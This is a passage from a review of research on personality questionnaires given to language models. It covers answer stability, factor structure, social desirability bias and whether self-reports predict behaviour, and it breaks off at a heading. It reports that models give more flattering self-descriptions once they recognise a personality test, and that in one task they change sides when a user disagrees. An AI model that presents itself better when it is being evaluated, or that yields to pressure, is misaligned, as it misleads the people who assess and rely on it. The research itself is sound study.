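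Reordering the questions alone changed the models' answers. Even in models above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of answers to the same question exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale. Larger models' answers varied less, although Tosato and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since a model that already answers 5 can only move down. Rewording the questions as well as reordering them made answers vary more in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but had no significant effect on the 19 smaller ones.

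Larger models also scored higher on agreeableness. This may help explain why Meyer and colleagues, who tested mostly open models with at most 70 billion parameters, found trait estimates near the midpoint.

A shift of 0.3 is easier to judge at the level of a facet. PERSIST did not measure facets, but if each answer on a four-item scale varied by 0.3, the total would vary by

0.3 × √4 = 0.6 points

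if the answers moved independently, or by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points if they all moved together. On a scale from 4 to 20, neither would turn a humble profile into a boastful one. Either could reverse the order of two models that were a point apart, which is a real danger when models differ as little as they seem to.

People's answers also vary. In the HEXACO retest study by Henry and colleagues, the median correlation for a single item over 13 days was .65. If people's answers to such an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical variation within one person is √(1 − .65), or about 0.6 points. That is twice the 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues treat as evidence of deep instability. The comparison favors the models, because people had nearly two weeks to change their minds and the models were only given the same items in a different order. Still, it shows that a variation of 0.3 points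 doesn't by itself disqualify a questionnaire. Averaging over many orders and wordings would remove most of the models' variation, but it would take more queries.

Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit models, changing "Tends to find fault with others" to "Leans towards a critical tone", for example, and the answers varied just as much. Having the models reason step by step before each answer generally increased the variation. These results make it less likely that the instability comes only from using human questionnaires or from careless answering. With reasoning, the models became more certain of each answer but agreed less with their own answers from other runs, apparently because they found different justifications each time. A single confident answer from a reasoning model is therefore a poor guide to its next answer.

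### After a long conversation

Users are often well into a long conversation with a model, where a score that was stable across fresh sessions may no longer apply. Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history, using earlier items from the same questionnaire as the history. This made models below 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger models less variable. The experiment didn't test how a model would describe itself after an hour of argument or friendly chat.

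*Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters or real people in simulated conversations on different topics, then answer a questionnaire about personal values. It tested whether the characters kept their rank order on each value when the topic changed. Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi models, but every model was less stable than people are. These results concern values and assigned roles, so they are only indirect evidence about the personality of a default assistant.

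*Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' self-reports with observers' ratings as conversations went on. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the self-reports of models with strongly marked personas rose by only 0.20 points, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the wording of the persona prompt. With moderate personas, self-reports did not change on average, while observers' ratings fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. A researcher who repeated only the questionnaire would have concluded that the personas were stable.

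An experiment on compliance could follow the same plan. Researchers would ask the cooperation items, insult the model or dispute its correct answers for 20 turns, and then ask the items again. Independent raters would judge the model's replies during those turns. Without their ratings, researchers couldn't tell whether a model with an unchanged cooperation score had stayed patient or had kept describing itself as patient while giving combative replies.

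### Answers that look good

Scores can also shift when a model detects that it is taking a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire on the five NEO domains. They varied the number of items in each prompt and started a new session for each batch. As the batches grew, the scores moved towards the end of each scale that people generally admire.

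GPT-4 moved furthest. With one item per prompt its agreeableness was 3.64, and with 20 it was 4.41. Its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five domains was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take an ordinary person to about the 88th percentile. For all eight models, the team compared batches of one with batches of ten:

| Model | Average shift (points) | In human standard deviations |
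|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Two results from Salecha and colleagues count against the idea that scores shift in longer batches because the model has more earlier answers to continue, and not because of the test's purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, a single item per prompt had about the same effect as a batch of five. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

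In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that models pick up the habit from human text and from reinforcement learning that rewards likeable replies, so they wouldn't need specific training on personality tests to develop it.

GPT-4's single-item score may also be biased, so it is not necessarily the model's true level. For instance, the model might tend to choose the neutral option when a lone question about its feelings has no obvious purpose. Separate sessions also don't always give moderate scores. AI Psychometrics Lab asked one item at a time and still found an average agreeableness of 4.35. Newer models may need only one statement to recognise a personality test, or their training may have made the favourable self-description their default.

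### Why balanced items do not remove it

Balancing forward and reversed items cancels a habit of agreeing, but a preference for flattering answers survives, because it favours the same answers as real agreeableness would. Let d be the strength of this preference, and keep θ for the trait, k for the keying and b for the habit of agreeing. On agreeableness items, the flattering answer is nearly always the one that raises the score, so d acts in the direction of k:

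x = m + k(θ + d − m) + b + ε

Comparing forward and reversed items still removes b but leaves θ + d, the trait level plus the desirability bias. A model with a trait level of 3.5 and a bias of 0.8 scores 4.3, the same as a model with a trait level of 4.3 and no bias. On neuroticism, the flattering answer lowers the score, so the result is θ − d. A respondent with average traits and a large d would therefore look agreeable and calm, as assistants usually do.

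Salecha and colleagues' reversal experiment fits this account, with a complication. When they worded every item positively, GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points. When they reversed every item, it was 0.37. A change in the habit of agreeing would push the two versions in opposite directions, while a change in d would push both the same way. The average of the two shifts therefore gives a rough estimate of the part due to desirability:

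(0.76 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.57

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, about three quarters of the shift with positive wording comes from desirability. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 interpreted the reversed items as accurately as the others. The reversed items contained negations, and if GPT-4 misinterpreted some of them, the true share could be higher.

### What it does to cooperation and modesty

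Salecha and colleagues published only domain scores, but the items on Johnson's short form suggest how social desirability bias would affect facet scores. On the cooperation facet, denying that one yells, insults people or takes revenge makes an assistant look good, and each denial raises the score. Agreeing with "Love a good fight" looks less bad, since some people admire a fighter, but a polite assistant would probably deny that too. We should therefore expect a score near 20 both from a peaceable model and from one that has merely learned which answers sound peaceable.

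Modesty is less straightforward because humility and competence are both attractive in an assistant. The desirable response to "Boast about my virtues" and "Believe that I am better than others" is to deny them. The other two items, which include "Think highly of myself," could describe healthy confidence or conceit. If a model giving desirable answers treats them as conceit, it will deny all four items and score high on modesty. If it treats them as confidence, it will agree with those two and score nearer the middle.

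Bodroža and colleagues found that Llama 3 scored more than one standard deviation above people on honesty-humility. It also scored 4.60 on a scale designed to catch people who exaggerate their competence and importance, where the human average was 3.41 and the standard deviation 0.86. GPT-4o also scored high on that scale, at 4.45. Llama 3's answers look more like a collection of attractive self-descriptions than the views of a humble respondent.

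A really kind assistant would also give the socially desirable answers, so a single high agreeableness score could reflect real kindness. But kindness doesn't explain why GPT-4's score rises by 0.77 points when it is given 20 questions instead of one.

Researchers could reduce the bias toward flattering answers by asking a model to choose between equally flattering statements, such as "I forgive people quickly" and "I check my work carefully". The bias would then affect both options about equally. However, these choices would show only which trait is stronger in a model, not how forgiving it is in absolute terms.

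### What stability can prove

Large shifts on retesting would be strong evidence against reading a facet score as a disposition. Small shifts show that something consistent produces the answers, but not what it is. A score's correlation with behaviour cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, even if the behaviour is measured perfectly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found correlations of at least .965 between repeated runs of a questionnaire written for models, which puts the limit at about .98. High reliability doesn't guarantee any correlation, so a score this stable could still be unrelated to behaviour.

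A trained self-description could pass every test of stability without accurately describing how the model behaves. If developers have consistently rewarded humble statements about the assistant, the model may deny boasting regardless of the order or wording of the questions or the number of turns in the conversation.

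## Whether the facets hang together in models as they do in people

People who deny boasting also tend to deny feeling superior, and people who rarely quarrel tend to trust others. Correlations like these make up the internal structure of a test. Stable answers don't guarantee them, because a model could give the same 300 answers every day even if its answers to the modesty statements were unrelated to one another.

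*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case that models reproduce the human pattern. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

### 1,250 simulated people from one model

Correlations can only be computed across respondents who differ, and a single model gives nearly the same answers each time it receives the same prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt, using 50 short self-descriptions from an existing set of dialogues, such as "I like to remodel homes", and telling the model to answer as someone who fits the description. They combined each description with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

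Each of them rated 419 statements: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the BFI, and 75 from eleven scales on related matters such as aggression and creativity. The team presented every statement separately to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, and recorded the answer option to which each model assigned the highest probability.

A domain counted as reliable if alpha and two similar indices all reached .70. For convergent validity, a model's IPIP-NEO scores had to correlate at .60 or more with its BFI scores for the same domains, such as agreeableness with agreeableness. For discriminant validity, those correlations had to exceed the correlations between different domains, such as agreeableness and extraversion, by at least .40 on average.

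| Model | Alpha, agreeableness | Same domain, two questionnaires | Different domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .97 | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .97 | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .95 | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .92 | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .93 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .88 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .31 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
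| Llama 2 70B (base) | .02 | .00 | .03 | −.02 |

The correlations in the table are averages over the five domains. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly passed, although Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini fall just below the threshold for discriminant validity in one of the paper's tables and just above it in another. Every base model failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was reliable, but its scores did not clearly distinguish the domains from one another.

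The team also checked whether agreeableness correlated negatively with self-reported aggression, as it strongly does in people. Llama 2-Chat, Mixtral Instruct and the PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters showed this correlation at moderate to excellent strength. This result bears most directly on compliance, since the cooperation statements are about yelling, insults and revenge. But the aggression scores are also self-reports, so the correlation is between two sets of questionnaire answers.

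The 1,250 respondents are not independent, because they share 50 descriptions. If the descriptions caused all the differences between respondents, the effective sample size would be 50. The main finding would still hold, since the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of .90 would run from about .83 to .94.

It says little about facets, however. Serapio-García and colleagues report reliability and validity by domain, and a domain's alpha cannot reveal whether it contains distinct facets. GPT-4o's alpha of .97 over 60 agreeableness statements implies an average correlation of about .35 between them. Let w be the average correlation between statements from the same facet, and c the average between statements from different facets. Each statement has 9 partners in its own facet and 50 in the other five, so

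average correlation = (9w + 50c) / 59

If w and c are both .35, alpha is .97, but the statements reflect one broad tendency to answer agreeably and the six facets do not measure distinct traits. If w is .60 and c is .305, the average is again .35 and alpha is again .97, but two facets correlate at only .305 / .60 = .51 once random error is removed.

### How far a prompt can move the scores

The team then tried to set the traits with prompts that combined 104 adjectives with nine levels of intensity, describing someone as anything from "extremely self-important" to "extremely humble". In eleven of the twelve models tested, the requested level and the resulting IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest settings, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

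Setting all five domains at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt targeted agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it targeted all five domains.

The prompts also changed what the models wrote. Four models composed social media updates in character, and a separate program estimated the writer's personality from the text. The requested level of agreeableness correlated with the estimate at .77 for Flan-PaLM 540B, .79 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, .84 for Mixtral and .89 for GPT-4o. Across all five domains, questionnaire scores and text estimates correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. This difference may overstate how much more closely test and text are linked in models, because correlations rise when respondents differ more. A sample with 2.2 times the usual human spread would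 raise .38 to .67 without any closer link. Prompts that ask for "extremely" high and low levels could produce some of that extra spread.

These experiments show that large models can keep up a described character across a questionnaire and a writing task. They do not show whether the models can tell modesty from compliance. The agreeableness prompts used eleven pairs of adjectives together, including "cooperative" and "humble", so they pushed both facets in the same direction. It would be more informative to prompt a model to be humble but quarrelsome, or conceited but quick to give way, and check whether the two scores diverge.

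### Agreement with opposites, and models that do not fit

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, who later argued against using human tests for AI, directly tested whether the personality structure found in people also holds in language models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023, published in 2025). They began with 50 IPIP statements on the five domains, comparing the answers of Llama 2 70B Chat and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of 1,015,342 people who had responded online.

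They found that the models tended to endorse both a statement and its opposite. Their index of this habit is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after recoding. With F and R as the averages before recoding,

index = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

which is twice the bias b that Meyer and colleagues calculate. The index was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two, so b was roughly 0.3 and 0.75. If the same lean carried over to Johnson's short form, it would take 1.2 points off GPT-4's cooperation and modesty scores and 3 points off those of the other models. GPT-4's index exceeded that of 89 per cent of people, which is high but not outside the human range.

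The second experiment used the 60-item BFI-2 and 100 personas per model. Sühr and colleagues ran confirmatory factor analyses, which test a structure specified beforehand. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of a baseline)

Here χ² measures misfit, df is the number of degrees of freedom, and the baseline is a model in which the items are unrelated. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and the paper treats .95 as acceptable. In the table, the first figure comes from asking all items in one conversation and the second from asking each separately.

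| Respondents | One factor per domain | Three facets per domain | All five domains together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 personas | .78 / .74 | .55 / .50 | .58 / .53 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | .74 / .51 | .39 / .39 | .36 / .24 |
| Llama 2 personas | .49 / .47 | .61 / .46 | .32 / .29 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |

No model reached the .95 cutoff, but neither did the human figure of .71, which comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. Replication Index's *the misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019) explains that such failures are common in human data because the usual test leaves out the secondary loadings that exploratory analyses typically find, so a bad fit need not mean that the traits are missing. The models are also at a disadvantage because a five-factor analysis with 60 items and only 100 personas will look worse than one with a large sample, even if the five factors are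 real.

The exploratory analysis imposes no such rule, and its results are worse for the models. In people, the BFI-2 items fall into five blocks, one per domain, with forward and reversed items at opposite ends. None of the three models produced those blocks under any prompt, and only GPT-4 showed some separation of forward from reversed items.

The column for three facets per domain is the closest any of these studies comes to testing facets, but its figures average over all the domains, and the BFI-2 has no modesty facet. GPT-4's CFI also fell from .78 with a single factor to .55 with three facets. A lack of facets can't explain that drop, because a model with three correlated facets includes the single-factor model as a special case, in which the facets correlate perfectly, so allowing facets should hardly reduce the fit. The analysis may have forbidden the facets to correlate, or the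 estimation may have gone wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence against facets in language models and no evidence for them.

### Four hundred runs of the same model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested models without personas. They gave the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of dark traits to 365 people in the UK, and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Runs of the same model differed only because of random sampling and the temperature, which the team drew at random between 0 and 1.

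In people, the expected six-factor structure fitted the HEXACO answers only moderately, with a CFI of .75. The analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers did not reach a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so no factor analysis of its answers was possible.

The team then derived the factors from the data. The human answers formed largely sensible groups. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the leading factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever their subject, which is what a habit of agreeing or disagreeing would produce. GPT-4 also had a small factor made up only of items from honesty-humility, the HEXACO domain that includes modesty. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures did not produce a sensible structure either.

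In people, honesty-humility, a trait close to modesty, correlated −.50 with grandiose entitlement, as expected of near opposites. The correlation was −.22 for GPT-4 and −.13 for GPT-4 Turbo, but +.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where runs that scored higher on humility also tended to score higher on entitlement. Peereboom and colleagues warn that researchers who looked only at such correlations would have declared the test valid for GPT-4, even though the test's items did not form the expected factors.

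Their design shares a weakness with the earlier openness experiment on GPT-4, because a fixed trait cannot produce correlations between runs of one model. They acknowledge this but reply that the link between humility and the dark traits should at least have kept its direction. However, correlations within one individual need not match those between individuals. For example, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation of +.41 is a good reason to distrust differences between its runs, but it doesn't establish that the model lacks a constant level of humility.

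### Personas, runs and models

The positive and negative results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies correlate different things. An answer to statement i can be written as

xᵢ = aᵢ + Mᵢ + Pᵢ + Rᵢ

where aᵢ is the average answer, Mᵢ is what the particular model adds, Pᵢ is what the persona adds and Rᵢ is what varies from run to run. Serapio-García and colleagues held the model fixed and correlated the P terms. Peereboom and colleagues correlated the R terms. Anyone who compares default assistants correlates the M terms. Nothing in the equation requires the three sets of correlations to agree, so a model can have a clear human structure across personas and none across runs.

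| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What a modesty factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Many personas of one model | The described characters differ | The model knows which modest answers go together in a person |
| Many runs of one model | Chance, temperature, earlier answers | The model's self-description is humbler in some runs than in others |
| Many models | Training and post-training differ | Some assistants describe themselves as more modest than others |

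This does not settle every disagreement. Sühr and colleagues took their personas from Serapio-García's study, and both groups tested Llama 2 70B Chat. They disagree mainly because they used different standards of proof. Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether total scores agree across questionnaires, while Sühr and colleagues checked whether individual items group as they do in people. Total scores can agree even when the items don't group as expected, because a total averages out many misplaced items.

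In their positive study, Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". They considered factor analysis inappropriate for their data, partly because they had reused the same personas with small changes to the instructions. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72 per cent of items loaded on the domain they belong to in people. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral Instruct, fewer than 45 per cent did, although Mixtral had passed the tests on total scores. For agreeableness, the factor scores still correlated between .73 and .83 with the ordinary totals in the four leading models.

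A user choosing between assistants needs to know whether the human structure holds across many models, which is where it is hardest to find. *Personality Without Persons?* used statements adapted to language models because the original human wording had not reached sufficient content validity. Across 244 models from 49 families, four of the five domains merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. At a correlation of .92, two scores share 85 per cent of their variance, so a model's score on one of these domains largely predicts its scores on the others.

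Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a similar concentration across a much wider range of questionnaires. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in those scores. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest component would have accounted for about 8 per cent. The HEXACO score correlated .93 with the component, ignoring sign, and a score from a questionnaire on socially desirable answering correlated .91.

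Models at one end of the component accept statements about feelings and bodily sensations more readily and socially desirable statements less readily. A model at the other end denies both inner experience and bad conduct. It would probably reject both "Have a high opinion of myself" and "Insult people", and so score high on modesty and cooperation for reasons that have little to do with either trait.

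The 47.1 per cent figure needs some care because Plisiecki and colleagues summarised each questionnaire by its strongest dimension, and a tendency common to all the questionnaires is likely to be the strongest dimension in many of them. Their method would discard a smaller, separate modesty dimension within the HEXACO before the final analysis. The study therefore shows that models differ in one large respect, but not whether they also differ in smaller ones.

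A questionnaire designed for models does give several dimensions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 items based on what models do, repeated each item 30 times, and extracted five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Deference sounds close to compliance, which suggests that models may differ in something similar. None of the five sounds like modesty. Repeating the items makes each model's average more precise, but the factors come from only 25 models, which is very few for 300 items.

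### Structure from wording alone

Even if a model's facet scores correlated across personas exactly as they do across people, similarity of meaning would be a simpler explanation than personality. Statements that belong to one trait tend to mean similar things, and a language model is good at recognising similar meanings.

Abdurahman, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Personality Assessment*, showed how well the wording of personality statements predicts people's answers. They used SBERT, a network that turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. Their data were 2,749 people's answers to 100 IPIP statements on the five domains. To predict a person's answer to a statement, the program averaged that person's answers to the five most similar statements it had already seen them answer. It had no information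 about which trait a statement belonged to or how it was keyed.

SBERT's predicted answers correlated with actual answers at .45 on average, compared with only .10 for predictions based on counting words from psychological categories. In a comparison covering 60 respondents, people who received a bonus for accuracy did no better than SBERT, averaging .49 to its .47. Some of this success must come from statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, since similar statements get similar levels of agreement. Even so, Abdurahman and colleagues also report that SBERT, which has had no training as an assistant and has no character to describe, can sort items into their traits from the wording alone.

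A small calculation shows how wording could become a factor structure. Represent each statement by a vector eᵢ of length 1 and the character in the prompt by a vector p, and suppose that the model's answer depends on how well the two match:

xᵢ = eᵢ · p

If the characters vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the answers to statements i and j is

correlation = eᵢ · eⱼ

which is the similarity of the two wordings. A factor analysis of the answers would then be a factor analysis of the English language. "Boast about my virtues" and "Think highly of myself" would load on one factor because they mean related things, whether or not anything modest lay behind the answers.

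Several findings fit this account. Human-like structure appears when models play characters and fades when the prompt supplies none. It is clearer in larger models, and Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind language understanding also help models emulate traits. Base models fail even though they know the language, so a model must also be able to follow the instruction to answer in character. Similarity of topic could also help explain why models agree with opposite statements, because "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted" are about the same thing. In a detailed test on three people, SBERT's worst result was a correlation of −.26, apparently because contradictory answers about conscientiousness averaged out to neutral predictions.

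Models have probably learned more than which sentences resemble each other. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to answer as those people would on nine other questionnaires, which covered topics such as stress, coping and resilience. They report that the models captured the correlations between the scales with "remarkable accuracy". The study also includes a program that uses only similarity of wording, so that researchers can separate what models have learned about people from what they could infer from the items' wording. Either kind of information would let a model play a modest person convincingly without being modest.

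Wording shapes people's answers as much as it shapes models' answers. SBERT predicted people's answers, and the Big Five grew out of the idea that languages develop words for the traits that matter. A factor structure alone is therefore weaker evidence in people than psychologists sometimes assume. But the human facets also have support from acquaintances' ratings, twin studies and retests over years, although that support is thin for modesty. For models, most of the evidence has to come from the factor structure.

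### What a test of the two facets would need

A facet-level test would have to show that the six agreeableness facets, including compliance and modesty, can be distinguished from one another. Schimmack argues that even in people, a proper test must model the facets first and then their relation to the domains, and that very few studies have done so. None of the studies above did this for the six NEO facets in language models. AI Psychometrics Lab collected answers on all thirty facets, but from only 12 models, and says that full construct validation is not its goal.

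The choice of respondents determines what a positive result would mean. Claiming that one assistant is more modest than another requires a sample of many assistants. A factor model with six facets of ten items each has 135 numbers to estimate, made up of 60 loadings, 60 error variances and 15 correlations between facets. Even 244 language models are not many for that, especially when they come from 49 families and closely related models give similar answers. Testing only cooperation and modesty would reduce the number of estimates to 41.

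The items must also allow researchers to remove response bias. On the 120-item form they don't, because the same bias enters both facet scores. Suppose that the two traits are completely unrelated across models, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the bias has a standard deviation of 0.4. Ignoring random error, the two scores would correlate at

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = .80

A researcher would wrongly conclude that compliant models are also modest, when the models share only a way of using the answer scale. The 300-item form is better if the analysis includes a separate factor for the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

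With suitable answers, the researcher would compare a two-factor model of cooperation and modesty with a one-factor model that merges them. If the one-factor model fits as well, the two scores measure the same thing in models and shouldn't have separate names. A second questionnaire would also help, such as the HEXACO scales for modesty and flexibility. The two modesty scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with compliance. This applies Serapio-García and colleagues' domain test to facets. A comparison with SBERT would then show how much of the pattern can be predicted from the items' wording alone.

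Serapio-García and colleagues have published the test data for their 18 models, with 1,250 simulated respondents each, so anyone could check whether the cooperation and modesty statements form two groups across personas. A model that confuses the two facets when it plays people is unlikely to keep them apart when it describes itself. Finding two groups would show that the model understands the distinction, but answering the question about the assistants themselves would still require testing many of them.

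## Whether the answers predict what models do

Someone who looks up an assistant's compliance score probably wants to know whether the assistant will back down when a user insists on a wrong answer. Stable scores and a sensible factor structure cannot show this, so researchers have to put the model into disputes and check whether its behaviour matches its answers on the inventory.

### How strong a link to expect

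Even in people, personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research going back to 1968 in which a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a specific behaviour. At .20, the trait accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. A good-natured man may still swear at other drivers, because traffic affects his behaviour too. A weak correlation in language models therefore does not by itself show that the inventories are invalid.

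The link grows when researchers average over many occasions, because the peculiarities of each one cancel out. If a trait correlates r with a single act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, the trait's correlation with the average of n acts is

R = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If a questionnaire score correlates .20 with a single act, and the acts correlate .10 with each other on average, the score should correlate .53 with the total over 20 acts. A model with a real disposition to yield should show it far more clearly over 20 arguments than in one.

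Small samples create the opposite problem, because they can miss real correlations. A researcher needs about 190 respondents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .20. The largest comparison between models in this section has 25 models, which gives about a one in six chance. A null result from so few models can rule out a strong correlation, but not one of the size usually found in people.

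### Before and after post-training

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first examined how post-training affects models' self-descriptions. They gave the 44-item BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation to six small base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, the domain that contains compliance and modesty, and a full standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied less under repeated prompting on every trait except agreeableness.

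The team then gave behavioural tasks to 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-association test measured social bias, and factual questions with confidence ratings measured honesty. In another task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with an opposing opinion from the user. The researchers counted how often the model changed sides and called this sycophancy. But the dilemmas have no correct answers, so switching doesn't make a model less accurate. The task is closer to a measure of deference, which is one part of the compliance facet.

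Each model did each task 27 times, with three repeats for every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, and the team checked whether its self-reported traits went with its behaviour across these runs. About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, which is more than chance should produce. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction that researchers find in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreeableness had the highest share of links in the human direction, at 62 per cent, although the confidence interval included 50 per cent.

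Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82 per cent. With 12 models, there is roughly a one in four probability that at least one would score this high by luck.

Han and colleagues also prompted the models to be agreeable, then tested how well a model's answers or its behaviour predicted whether it had received that persona prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95). A similar rise in changing sides multiplied those odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of .03).

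The second figure can be compared with the weak link found in humans. If that link held for models and the persona raised agreeableness by two standard deviations, changing sides should rise by about 0.4, and the coefficient for a gap that small would also be about .4. Across three ways of writing the persona, the estimates ran from −.05 to .32, so personas had somewhere between no effect and most of the effect that the human link predicts. The questionnaire results alone would have suggested a much larger effect.

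### Broad traits and specific intentions

The BFI may be too broad to predict behaviour in a specific task. Kocielnik and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier team, tested this by adding a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour. In this theory, people's attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control over it shape their intention, which predicts the action. The questionnaire's items name the situation, so the card game has "I intend to flip cards carefully" where the BFI might have a general item about being cautious. In people, such intentions correlate about .47 with behaviour.

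The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on nearly the same four tasks. At first they put the questionnaire and the task in a single conversation, where a link between answers and behavior is most likely to appear.

The BFI still did not reliably predict what the models did. The team picked two relevant traits for each task, including agreeableness for changing sides, which gave 88 correlations, each based on about 54 runs. Three were significant, but only one was in the expected direction. If we treat the runs as independent, we would expect about 27 significant correlations if the true correlation were .20 everywhere, and about four if there were no link. The result therefore falls well short of even the low human standard.

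The specific questions predicted behavior much better, with an average correlation of .40 on three of the tasks. The correlation was negative on the fourth, implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. This reversal sometimes appears in people who try hard to suppress a prejudice.

The researchers then moved the questionnaire into a separate conversation. The last two columns of the table show how closely the answers matched the behaviour in each set-up.

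| Task | Link in one conversation | Link across conversations | Answers match | Behaviour matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +.67 | +.53 | +.81 | +.45 |
| Changing sides | +.47 | −.07 | +.59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | +.22 | +.12 | +.23 | +.41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | +.52 | +.98 |

The link disappeared for changing sides. The models described their intentions in much the same way in both set-ups, but those descriptions no longer matched the runs in which they yielded. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. To answer it, the model had to evaluate a policy, either of judging independently or of deferring when unsure, and models tend to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. Qwen3 235B, which stood out in the earlier study, fell from an overall correlation of +.72 to −.14. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a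 clearly positive link across conversations. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent, but the correlation for changing sides reached only +.09.

If the cooperation items and the argument share a conversation, a model that has just denied loving a good fight may then avoid arguing, which would make the compliance scale look valid. Users' conversations don't include the questionnaire, so the separate conversations are the relevant test.

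The BFI has a reasonable defence, however. Both studies mainly looked for links across runs of the same model, which cannot reveal the effect of a trait that stays constant between runs. The specific questionnaire may have done better partly because it came in two opposite versions, which gave its answers a reason to vary. Kocielnik and colleagues write in an appendix that differences in self-report between models do correspond to differences in behaviour, so self-report can help people choose a model. This is the claim that matters to a buyer, and other researchers have tested it with more models.

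### Comparing one model with another

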